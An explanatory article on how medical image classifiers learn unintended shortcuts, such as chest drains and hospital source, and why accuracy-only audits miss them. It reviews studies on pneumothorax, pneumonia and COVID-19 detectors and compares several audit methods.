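# Unintended features learned by high-performing models and how output audits miss them

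## What an unintended feature is and what an output audit sees

An *unintended feature* is any property of the input that a model has learned without its developers intending it to, whether or not that property affects the model's answers. Developers judge a model mainly by how often it answers correctly on new examples, and a model can score well on such a test even if it has learned unintended features. The best-documented cases come from medical imaging, where some models detected a collapsed lung largely by the drain that doctors insert to treat it, and others encoded the patient's race.

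Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, observe that separate research communities use different names for much the same problem, including "shortcut learning", "simplicity bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", and that each community mostly cites its own work. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

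### Training and scoring an image classifier

To build a program that detects a single disease in chest X-rays, developers collect X-rays and label each one *ill* or *healthy*. They then randomly split the collection into a training set that the model learns from, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set that they hold back until the end. The test images are new to the model, but because the split is random, they otherwise resemble the training images.

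*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) describes the usual design, an encoder followed by a classification head. The encoder is a neural network, often with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It turns the pixels of an image into a shorter list of numbers called the *embedding*. The head, often just a weighted sum, turns the embedding into a probability that the patient is ill.

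Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty called the loss. The standard loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is −log p for each image, where p is the probability the model gave the correct label. The loss is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and training repeatedly makes the changes that lower it. The loss only compares a probability with a label, so it doesn't measure whether the model used the lungs to reach its answer.

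Developers then score the finished model on the test set. Accuracy is the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, sensitivity is the share of ill patients it classifies as ill, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it classifies as healthy. All three depend on the probability threshold above which a patient counts as ill. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) needs no threshold. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

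### An invented example: the printed mark

Suppose 1,000 patients have a chest X-ray at one hospital, and 100 of them are ill. Staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, which prints a small mark in the corner of the image. The mark appears on the images of 80 ill patients and 10 healthy ones.

A model that has learned only the rule "mark means ill", and nothing about lungs, finds 80 of the 100 ill patients, misses all 20 whose images lack the mark, and wrongly flags 10 of the 900 healthy patients. It is still right for 970 patients, which gives it an accuracy of 97.0%, a specificity of 98.9% and a sensitivity of 80%. Of the 90,000 possible pairs of an ill patient and a healthy one, the rule ranks the ill patient higher in 71,200 and ties in 18,600, for an AUC of 0.894.

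A random test split cannot reveal this. If the developers hold back 200 of the patients at random, they can expect about 20 ill patients in the test set, 16 of them with the mark, and about 180 healthy patients, two of them with the mark. The mark is as closely associated with the disease as it was in training, so the rule again scores about 97%. A larger test set would only estimate that figure more precisely. As Delzer and Bender point out, validation sets often carry the same false cue, so the score also stays high when developers compare versions of a model.

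A second model does read the lungs, and the mark makes no difference to its answers. It finds 80% of the ill patients and wrongly flags 10 of the 900 healthy ones. Its accuracy, specificity, sensitivity and AUC are identical to those of the mark rule, so anyone who sees only those four figures cannot tell which model they have. Looking through the errors would help only a little, because a test set of 200 contains only about four ill patients without the mark.

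Real images contain many cues of this kind. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists several that earlier studies found diagnostic models using, including the hospital where an X-ray was taken, the manufacturer of an MRI scanner, surgical ink on the skin, and the letters that mark left and right on a radiograph. Some cues are not obvious to a human reader, so inspecting the images will not always reveal them.

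### Encoded and used

Here, a *feature* is a property of the input that a model's internal numbers carry information about. A *shortcut* is an unintended feature that the model uses because it was correlated with the right answer in the training data. In the example, the first model uses the mark as a shortcut.

The lung reader is a less obvious case because its embedding may well contain the mark, since an encoder can pass on much that the head ignores. A model *encodes* a feature if someone can read it from the model's internal numbers, and *uses* the feature if the feature changes its answer. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, illustrate the difference with a program that screens résumés. The program may represent the applicant's gender, but its decision should not depend on it. An outside reader can see that a résumé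 mentions gender without knowing whether the score would have been different for an applicant of the other gender.

The distinction affects how a developer should respond to a finding. Removing a shortcut changes the model's answers by definition, whereas removing a feature that the model merely encodes may not change them. If that feature is left in, however, any new head later trained on the same embedding could use it.

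### Why training produces unintended features

Three papers from 2020 supplied most of the vocabulary that researchers still use to explain shortcuts. The first, an April survey titled *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), argued that many failures in vision, language and game-playing systems were instances of one problem. Its example was a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images of the same kind, but did no better than guessing when the positions no longer matched the shapes. At least three rules fit the original images, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test on similar images cannot show which rule the network learned. Geirhos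 and colleagues therefore defined a shortcut as a rule that passes the ordinary test but fails on data that differ systematically from the test data.

They traced part of the cause to the cross-entropy loss, which encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Fel and colleagues make the related point that, in training by backpropagation, two features that lower the loss equally well are equally good choices.

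In the printed-mark example, a model that has learned only that one patient in ten is ill has an average loss of 0.47 bits per patient. Once it has learned the mark, it can assign a probability of 89% to patients who have it and 2% to everyone else, and the loss falls to 0.18 bits. With cross-entropy, each image pushes the model's score by an amount proportional to the gap between the label and the predicted probability. For the 100 ill patients together, this push starts at 100 × 0.9 = 90 and drops to about 28 after the model has learned the mark. Less than a third of the original push remains for learning what diseased lungs look like, but it still has some effect, and a real model would probably end up using a mixture of the two cues.

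#### Simplicity bias

This calculation assumes that the model learns the mark first. Research on *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules, gives a reason to expect that. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined pairs of images, placing a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car in one class and a handwritten 1 above a truck in the other. Either half was enough, or nearly enough, to identify the class, and a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Four standard networks trained on the joined images used only the digit. Randomly swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, but randomly swapping the vehicles had no effect on their answers.

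In a second, more surprising experiment, Shah and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data with one simple feature that predicted the label 95% of the time and several complex ones that each predicted it perfectly. The networks relied on the simple feature and stayed at about 95% accuracy, although the same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was absent. So a model can rely on a shortcut even when doing so lowers its accuracy on the ordinary test.

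In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it. They built datasets in which they controlled both. When the intended feature predicted the label 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut had 64 times the amplitude in the input, networks relied on the shortcut more than an ideal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and adding layers increased it.

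*Sometimes less is more* (2026), which uses both terms, notes, however, that availability is much harder to define mathematically than predictivity. Developers therefore have no general formula for predicting which cue in an X-ray a network will favour.

Evidence has also weakened the claim that networks ignore complex features altogether. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that complex features can keep some of their predictive power, and points to experiments in which researchers recovered the intended feature by retraining only the final layer on suitable data. In those cases the network had encoded the feature, but its original final layer made too little use of it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests how an early preference for simple features might grow. Simple features take up more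 of a network's internal representation, and later layers may then rely more on whatever earlier layers represent strongly. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), the bias can harm some groups even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut like the printed mark, because their examples are more complex for the model.

Whether more data would help turns out to depend on the cue. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a choice of the shortest total description of the labels. A rule costs a fixed number of bits to state, plus a number of bits per example for the labels it predicts badly. The complex rule becomes cheaper once the number of examples exceeds

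(extra bits to state the complex rule) ÷ (bits it saves per example).

In the printed-mark example, a perfect lung reader would save 0.18 bits per patient compared with the mark. If describing the lung reader took 10,000 more bits than describing the mark (an invented figure), the savings would outweigh the extra bits after about 54,000 patients. By the same reasoning, still more data would let a network learn complicated signs of where an image came from, which may fail at a new site. Marty and colleagues therefore predict that networks learn the intended rule in a middle range of dataset sizes. Their networks followed the predicted sequence, but on coloured handwritten digits, where the experimenters could set the complexity of every cue, as researchers working with hospital images cannot.

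#### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. In their example from epidemiology, infections early in an outbreak grow at a rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so many pairs of β and D fit the counts equally well but can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

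D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same thing in neural networks by training models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Ten models for diabetic eye disease had similar AUCs on the ordinary test but varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The evidence from skin images was weaker, and the researchers called it exploratory. The most direct result on shortcuts came from language models that scored how similar two sentences are. Their agreement with human ratings stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, but how much they relied on gender stereotypes about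 occupations depended largely on the seed. The correlation between their gender associations for occupations and actual US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a *structural* failure, in which the best-scoring model has to use the unwanted cue. The printed mark could belong to either type. If the lungs alone show who is ill, a good model can ignore the mark, and an accident of training may decide whether developers get one that does. But if the mark also reflects a doctor's judgement, based on information outside the image, that a patient was too sick to move, it adds information that the lungs don't provide, and any model with the best possible score must use it.

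More recent work has examined how underspecification affects individual patients. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image, in groups of 50 that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. In their main experiments, all but two of 1,000 models were statistically indistinguishable by accuracy from the best of their group. Even so, the share of test images whose diagnosis depended on the choice of model ranged from 1.2% in one blood-cell experiment to 50% in one breast-ultrasound experiment. Larger networks reduced the disagreement where they also improved accuracy. But looking for disagreement between models would miss a shortcut they all share. Every model gave the same wrong answer for some images, and a shared shortcut would have that effect.

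### The output audit and the alternatives

An *output audit* scores a model's answers on ordinary test data without looking inside the model or altering the inputs. The accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUC in the printed-mark example all came from an output audit. Such an audit supports a conclusion about average performance on future patients from the same source, provided that the source stays the same. It provides much less evidence about smaller groups. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) warn that the larger subsets of patients can dominate overall figures. They use the term *hidden stratification* for unrecognised subsets in the data, within which a model may perform poorly without the overall score showing it.

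Some of the alternatives need only *black-box access*, meaning the ability to submit inputs and read the answers:

- *Subgroup analysis* scores the model separately on parts of the test data, such as patients with and without the mark. Someone has to record who belongs to which group.
- An *external test* uses data from a hospital or source that supplied none of the training data.
- A *counterfactual input* is a copy of an input with one thing changed. If erasing the mark changes the answer, the model uses the mark, as long as the editing has not disturbed anything else.

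D'Amour and colleagues describe three types of "stress test" that correspond closely to these methods, under the names stratified, shifted and contrastive evaluation.

Other methods generally need *white-box access*, which also opens up the model's internals:

- A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen model's embeddings to see whether some information is encoded there. Success shows that the model encodes the feature, and says nothing about use. Failure is not conclusive either: Fel and colleagues found that information could survive in a form that a simple linear probe misses and a more flexible one recovers.
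- An *attribution map*, or saliency map, is a picture of which parts of an input most affected the answer, by some method of estimation. Most methods need the model's internals, though some just cover parts of the image and watch the answer.
- A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features that people can try to name. Fel and colleagues used one to help find unwanted cues in a chest X-ray model.

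The table applies several of these methods to the two models in the example. It assumes that the external hospital has the same share of ill patients and produces similar images, except that they have no printed marks.

| Method | Access | Mark rule | Lung reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output audit | Black-box | 97.0% accuracy, AUC 0.894 | 97.0% accuracy, AUC 0.894 |
| Subgroup analysis: ill patients without the mark | Black-box, plus a record of the mark | Finds 0 of 20 | Finds about 16 of 20 |
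| External test | Black-box | 90.0% accuracy, AUC 0.5 | 97.0% accuracy, AUC 0.894 |
| Counterfactual input: mark erased from 80 ill patients | Black-box, plus image editing | 80 answers change | No answers change |
| Probe for the mark | White-box | Finds the mark | May also find the mark |

Subgroup analysis and counterfactual inputs use only the model's outputs, just as an output audit does. They succeed here because someone chose the inputs to separate the mark from the disease. To do that, an auditor has to suspect the mark already, and then has to choose the right metric to report. Among the 910 patients without the mark, the mark rule predicts "healthy" every time and is 97.8% accurate, slightly better than its overall accuracy. Only the sensitivity of zero or the AUC of 0.5 shows that the rule fails to detect disease in this group.

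An external test does not require anyone to guess the cue, but it works only if the cue behaves differently at the new site. The mark rule would pass again at a second hospital with the same portable machine and the same habits. Many models never undergo even this test. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted foundation models (models trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks) to medical images. They could confirm independent external validation in 173 (24.5%).

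## Pneumothorax detectors that relied on chest drains

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air enters the space between the lung and the chest wall and keeps the lung from expanding fully. Small ones are hard to see on an X-ray, and radiologists often miss them, but an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube inserted between the ribs to let the air out. The drain shows up clearly on later X-rays.

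A chest drain usually means that a doctor has already found and treated the pneumothorax. An automatic detector would be most useful for patients whose pneumothorax nobody has noticed yet, and those patients have no drain. However, many datasets give both groups the same label and don't label the drain.

### The gap between patients with and without drains

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues published a short paper on hidden stratification in 2019 and a fuller version in 2020. They examined a DenseNet-121, a common type of image network, which another researcher had trained on the CXR14 dataset to reproduce a well-known published system. CXR14, which the US National Institutes of Health released in 2017, contains 112,120 frontal chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software extracted its labels for 14 findings from radiologists' reports.

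The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to the published figure, so it would have passed an output audit. A radiologist on the team then recorded which pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. At a threshold with 50% specificity, the model missed 1% of the pneumothoraces with drains and 15% of those without.

The overall AUC stayed high because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains. Because the AUC compares pairs of ill and healthy patients, the overall figure is an average weighted by subgroup size if the same disease-free images serve for both subgroups:

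overall AUC = (share with drains × AUC with drains) + (share without drains × AUC without drains).

Suppose a model scored 0.94 on the cases with drains and could only guess on the rest. Its overall AUC would still be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.85, only slightly below the real model's 0.87. (The published figures do not fit the formula exactly. They would give 0.91, so they probably do not all come from the same set of images.)

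Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the comparison with models trained on CheXpert, a Stanford dataset of 224,314 chest X-rays. Two data science students with no experience of medical imaging labelled the drains. The researchers built test sets that differed only in whether half, all or none of the pneumothorax cases had drains. The first row of the table gives the result from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, and the other two give those from Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues for models trained on 24,000 images.

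| Training data | Test data | AUC, mixed cases | AUC, with drains | AUC, without drains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXR14 | CXR14 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | CXR14 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The last row is an external test. A developer could have seen from the drop in the mixed score, from 0.81 to 0.74, that something was wrong, but not what. AUC fell by 0.11 for patients without drains, compared with 0.04 for patients with them. An external test set in which every pneumothorax patient had a drain would have given 0.81, the same as the mixed score on CheXpert. Increasing the training data from 4,000 to 24,000 images narrowed the gap on CheXpert only from 0.10 to 0.08. All the disease-free images in these tests also lacked drains, so the results do not show how often a drain alone would cause a false positive.

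Such a gap can have other causes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle, so a model that ignored drains might also do worse on them. The labels for undrained cases may also be less accurate. The team reports a positive predictive value of 0.90 for cases with drains and 0.60 for cases without, apparently for the model's predictions. But Oakden-Rayner's earlier review of the images, *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), gives the same two figures for the accuracy of the labels. If only 60% of the undrained cases showed a pneumothorax, even a perfect detector would have an AUC of only about 0.80 on them (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5), and the model's 0.77 would look much less like a failure.

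Bad labels do not explain the score of 0.94 on treated patients as easily. The same review found that X-rays with drains often showed no other sign of a pneumothorax. To rank those images highly, the model had to use the drain or something that tends to accompany one, such as other tubes. This is close to what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure, because a model that ignored drains would have scored lower on the ordinary test, whatever its random seed.

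### Three ways of finding a hidden subgroup

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three methods for finding subgroups like this one. In *schema completion*, someone decides in advance which subgroups matter, labels the test images by subgroup and scores the model on each one.

They first tried it on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower types. A network trained only on the broad classes did more than 30 percentage points worse on some types than on their broad class as a whole. They also tested how rarity affects a subgroup by removing three quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data. Accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on all marine mammals fell only from 69% to 65%.

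The next example was a hip-fracture detector from the Royal Adelaide Hospital with an AUC of 0.994. At its operating threshold, it found 98.1% of the 643 fractures in the test set, but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist described as subtle and 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, a less common type. The subgroups' AUCs did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, so a subgroup analysis that reported only AUC would have missed the lower sensitivity.

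MURA, a public dataset of bone and joint X-rays, has only two labels, normal and abnormal. A DenseNet-169 trained on it had an overall AUC of 0.91. Its AUC was 0.98 on images with metal implants but only 0.76 on images with degenerative joint disease. Rarity cannot explain this gap, because joint disease appeared in 43% of the abnormal images and implants in only 11%. Joint disease is harder to see on an X-ray than metal, and the original labels had marked only 60% of joint-disease cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this failure was unlikely to harm patients, because degenerative joint disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

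Schema completion works only for subgroups that someone has thought of. In *error auditing*, a person looks for patterns in the model's mistakes. A radiologist first found the drain problem in the CXR14 model this way, by reviewing examples of its false positives and false negatives and noticing that pneumothoraces without drains were unusually common among the missed cases. The team labeled the drains and calculated the separate AUCs only after this review.

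However, Oakden-Rayner had already seen how common drains were while reviewing the dataset, so he had some idea what to look for in the audit. An auditor who did not know what a drain implied might have missed the pattern. Rare subgroups are also difficult to audit because they may produce too few errors for anyone to notice.

#### Clustering the embeddings

The third method needs less of an expert's time. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the model's embeddings for all the test images in one class, such as pneumothorax, and applied k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into k clusters around central points. They tried every k from 2 to 5. For each k, they considered only clusters of more than 100 images and picked the two whose error rates differed most. They then kept the pair whose centres were farthest apart. If the model fails mainly on one type of image, that type should be more common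 in the cluster with the higher error rate.

Clustering worked well for pneumothorax. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, which shows that the model encoded the drain or something closely associated with it. On MURA, the two clusters were almost the same, with implants in 29% and 26% of their images and joint disease in 12% and 8%.

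K-means can separate images only by differences that the embedding captures. A drain is easy to see and predicted the pneumothorax label, so training would have encouraged the CXR14 model to represent it strongly. The MURA model had to put implants, fractures and worn joints into the single class "abnormal", so training did little to reward distinguishing between them. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it.

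Clustering may not always work, even for drains. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues plotted the embeddings of one of their CheXpert models in two dimensions. Pneumothorax cases were clearly separate from other X-rays, but cases with and without drains overlapped much more. Reducing an embedding to two dimensions can hide a real separation, so the plot does not prove that clustering would have failed.

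Clustering also does not identify what the images in a cluster have in common. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could measure its success because they already knew about the drains. Without that knowledge, someone would have had to compare the two clusters to find the difference.

### A commercial detector without the gap

In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence that a detector can avoid this weakness. They tested Annalise CXR, a commercial product trained to recognise 124 findings, including chest drains. The training labels therefore distinguished the treatment from the disease.

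The test set contained 2,557 examinations from Australian clinics and a US hospital dataset. Three specialist radiologists labelled each one with access to the patient's earlier and later images and any CT reports, which should have made the labels much more reliable than those software had extracted for CXR14. Seah and colleagues scored the product separately on patients without drains, patients without fractures, patients without air under the skin, and patients who were not upright for the X-ray. They did this for both simple pneumothorax and tension pneumothorax, in which the structures in the middle of the chest shift towards the opposite side. They treated a subgroup's AUC as non-inferior if the confidence interval ruled out a drop of more than 0.05 from the overall figure.

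The product met that standard in all eight comparisons. For simple pneumothorax, its AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in patients without drains. For tension pneumothorax, the figures were 0.997 and 0.998. The test set also included at least 169 patients with a drain but no pneumothorax, in whom a model that relied on drains would raise false alarms.

The largest drop, to 0.968, was for simple pneumothorax in patients who were not upright. This was also the only one of the four subgroups that the training labels did not cover. Seah and colleagues called the result circumstantial evidence that detailed labelling helps, though they noted that a pneumothorax is harder to see in these patients anyway.

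Annalise.ai, which makes the product, funded the study, and nine of the 11 authors, not including Oakden-Rayner, were its employees or on secondment to it. The test images came from the same population as the training images, and only 65 simple and 39 tension pneumothoraces lacked a drain. The researchers did not compare the product with an otherwise identical model trained without the drain label. The results show that a detector can avoid the gap on data like its training data, but not that the extra labels were the reason.

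A later test of the same product found weaker subgroups in a different task. Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, reported that version 2.0 detected three kinds of medical tube with AUCs above 0.99. It was less good at judging whether a tube was in the right place, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91, and did worst on a thin catheter inserted through the arm. It also failed to flag ten poorly placed breathing tubes. All ten patients also had another tube or an endoscope in the oesophagus, so the team suspected another hidden subgroup.

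### Searching for subgroups that nobody has labelled

Detailed labels protect only against the subgroups they cover. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to automate the search for the rest.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, adapted a method called DOMINO. It represents each image by the diagnostic model's prediction and an embedding from a separate, general-purpose image model, then sorts the images into 15 groups. The separate model is useful because it may capture artefacts that are not obvious in the diagnostic model's embedding. The method needs no diagnoses or patient records to form the groups, but measuring accuracy within them still requires the correct diagnoses.

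In a test with artificial marks added to chest X-rays, it found groups whose accuracy matched that of the subgroups defined by a hidden mark. On unaltered CheXpert images, with an enlarged heart as the target, it repeatedly found groups with less than 60% accuracy, while most groups scored around 90%. Splitting the same images by 20 recorded attributes, including sex, age and other diseases, produced no group with accuracy that low.

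However, the low-scoring groups did not correspond well to any of those attributes, so the researchers could not say what the images in them had in common. The method itself may also account for part of the difference. It sorts images partly by the model's prediction, so it can group images on which the model was uncertain, and accuracy on those will be low whatever they show. The same concern applies to its most dramatic result, a group of 738 skin images that the classifier got right only 5% of the time. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, so a group of mostly benign lesions that the classifier had labeled malignant would look much the same.

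*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPRA, a method that produces groups that are easier to interpret. It is meant for hospitals without usable records of attributes such as patient age or image quality. CAPRA uses separate classifiers to estimate these attributes from the image, then corrects the estimated probabilities using a small set of images with known attributes. An auditor can then score the diagnostic model within each estimated group.

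Li and colleagues report that this revealed differences that recorded attributes alone had missed. They also combined CAPRA with five existing training methods meant to improve a model's performance on its worst group. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) in CheXpert, accuracy in the worst group rose by 2 to 13 percentage points with four of the methods and fell by 3 points with the fifth, which had been the best of the five before CAPRA was added. CAPRA is an automated form of schema completion in that it searches only along attributes someone has named in advance, so it would reveal a problem with drains only if drains were on the list.

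Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, grouped X-rays whose frequency profiles had a similar shape, rather than using named attributes or embeddings. Each short profile, computed with a Fourier transform, measures how much of the image is broad shading and how much is fine detail or noise. They argue that a network learns to discard irregularities in an image, so its embedding may not show what causes it to fail.

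The AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and with the same mix of labels, in some cases nearly twice as much. It was often markedly lower for X-rays with very unusual profiles, though in a few datasets it was higher. Neither the visible content of the images nor the patients' demographics readily explained the differences. The method would probably miss drains, because a thin tube changes the overall profile little and the profile discards the position and direction of everything in the image.

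These three studies tested their methods on chest findings other than pneumothorax, so they don't show whether any of the methods would have detected the reliance on drains. Suitable test data exist. *LADDER* (2024), which describes a language-based method for finding subgroups on which a model fails, uses CXR14 images with drain annotations.

### AI agents that judged a model's features

In November 2026, Fel and colleagues tested a different approach on chest drains. They started with RAD-DINO, an existing chest X-ray encoder, and trained only a final linear layer to detect pneumothorax. They deliberately used a training set in which pneumothorax and drains always occurred together, with 576 patients who had both and 576 who had neither. The test set contained 25 patients for each of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy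 on whichever combination the model classifies least accurately.

The classifier got 33.3% of its worst group right, which is below chance. The same final layer reached 56.0% after training on data in which drains were equally common with and without pneumothorax. Since the encoder was identical, the difference shows that the first classifier used the drain, whereas a gap in AUC between subgroups could have other explanations.

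To find the cause automatically, Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder that split the encoder's activity into 12,288 features. They kept the 120 that best separated pneumothorax images from other training images. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, then described what each feature responded to and scored it out of 10. One version of the agent scored how clearly a feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and another scored how far it marked something other than evidence of pneumothorax.

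Neither version had access to drain labels, but both gave high scores to features that responded to drains. With a cut-off of 8, the tube version selected 24 features and the broader version 38. The broader selection also included features for heart-monitor leads, printed text and the edges of the image. The encoder represented all of these, but the scores alone do not show which of them the classifier used.

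The researchers used the selected features to identify the embedding directions that represented the unwanted cues. They then retrained the final layer with a penalty on any influence those directions had on the model's answer. In several versions of the experiment, this method matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced training.

The drain was easier to find here than it would be in ordinary data, because it predicted the training labels perfectly. The tube agent's instructions named drains, and even the broader agent's instructions mentioned medical equipment. The repair also depended on some drain labels. The researchers calculated the unwanted directions from 600 images, half with drains and half without, and chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires knowing which patients have drains. Balanced training, their reference for success, did not produce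 a reliable detector either, since it still misclassified 44% of its worst group.

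## COVID-19 detectors that recognised where an image came from

In 2020, researchers published many models that appeared to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Developers had often taken images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another, so a model could score well by recognising the source. This correlation between an image's origin and the diagnosis, called *source confounding*, had already caused a milder problem in pneumonia detectors.

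### Pneumonia models that could tell hospitals apart

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH; the CXR14 images), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Many of the Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to leave the ward for an X-ray, and the hospital's images were also labelled more loosely.

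A DenseNet-121 trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two sources together. It did much worse within each source, with an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It scored 0.815 in an external test on the Indiana images.

The pooled AUC can exceed both separate figures because it also compares patients across hospitals. If pneumonia was as common in the test set as in the whole collection, about 73% of the possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient matched an ill Mount Sinai patient with a healthy NIH patient. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of those pairs right. It ties on the 25% of pairs from the same hospital and gets the other 2% wrong, for an AUC of about 0.73 + 0.25 ÷ 2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule.

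A network can apply such a rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. A separate network, trained for that purpose, identified the correct hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. The metal letters that technicians place beside a patient to mark left or right were a strong clue, but covering them would not have hidden the source. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

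Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates also differed (41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% for the emergency department). Source confounding can therefore arise even within one hospital.

These results show that the images contain information about their source, but not that the pneumonia model used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and only the rates at the two hospitals changed.

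| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | Internal AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal AUC rose regardless of which hospital had more pneumonia, while the AUC on the Indiana images fell. This is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut. The size of the fall is uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The lowest Indiana AUC, 0.641, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.552 to 0.730.

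### How the source became a perfect cue

Both hospitals in the pneumonia study had ill and healthy patients, so calculating the AUC within each hospital could have revealed that the pooled figure was inflated. Many early COVID-19 datasets did not allow this check because each source contained only one diagnosis. The positive images came mainly from a public GitHub repository that collected X-rays from scientific papers and websites, and the negative images came from older datasets. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

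Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, showed in April 2020 that a network could recognise where a chest X-ray came from with most of the lungs hidden. They resized images from the GitHub repository and three other datasets so that the shorter side measured 360 pixels, then covered the centre of each with a black square 300 pixels wide. AlexNet, a small network, could still tell the repository's images from those of each other dataset, with AUCs from 0.93 to 0.99. Adjusting the contrast and cropping the images to similar proportions did little to prevent this.

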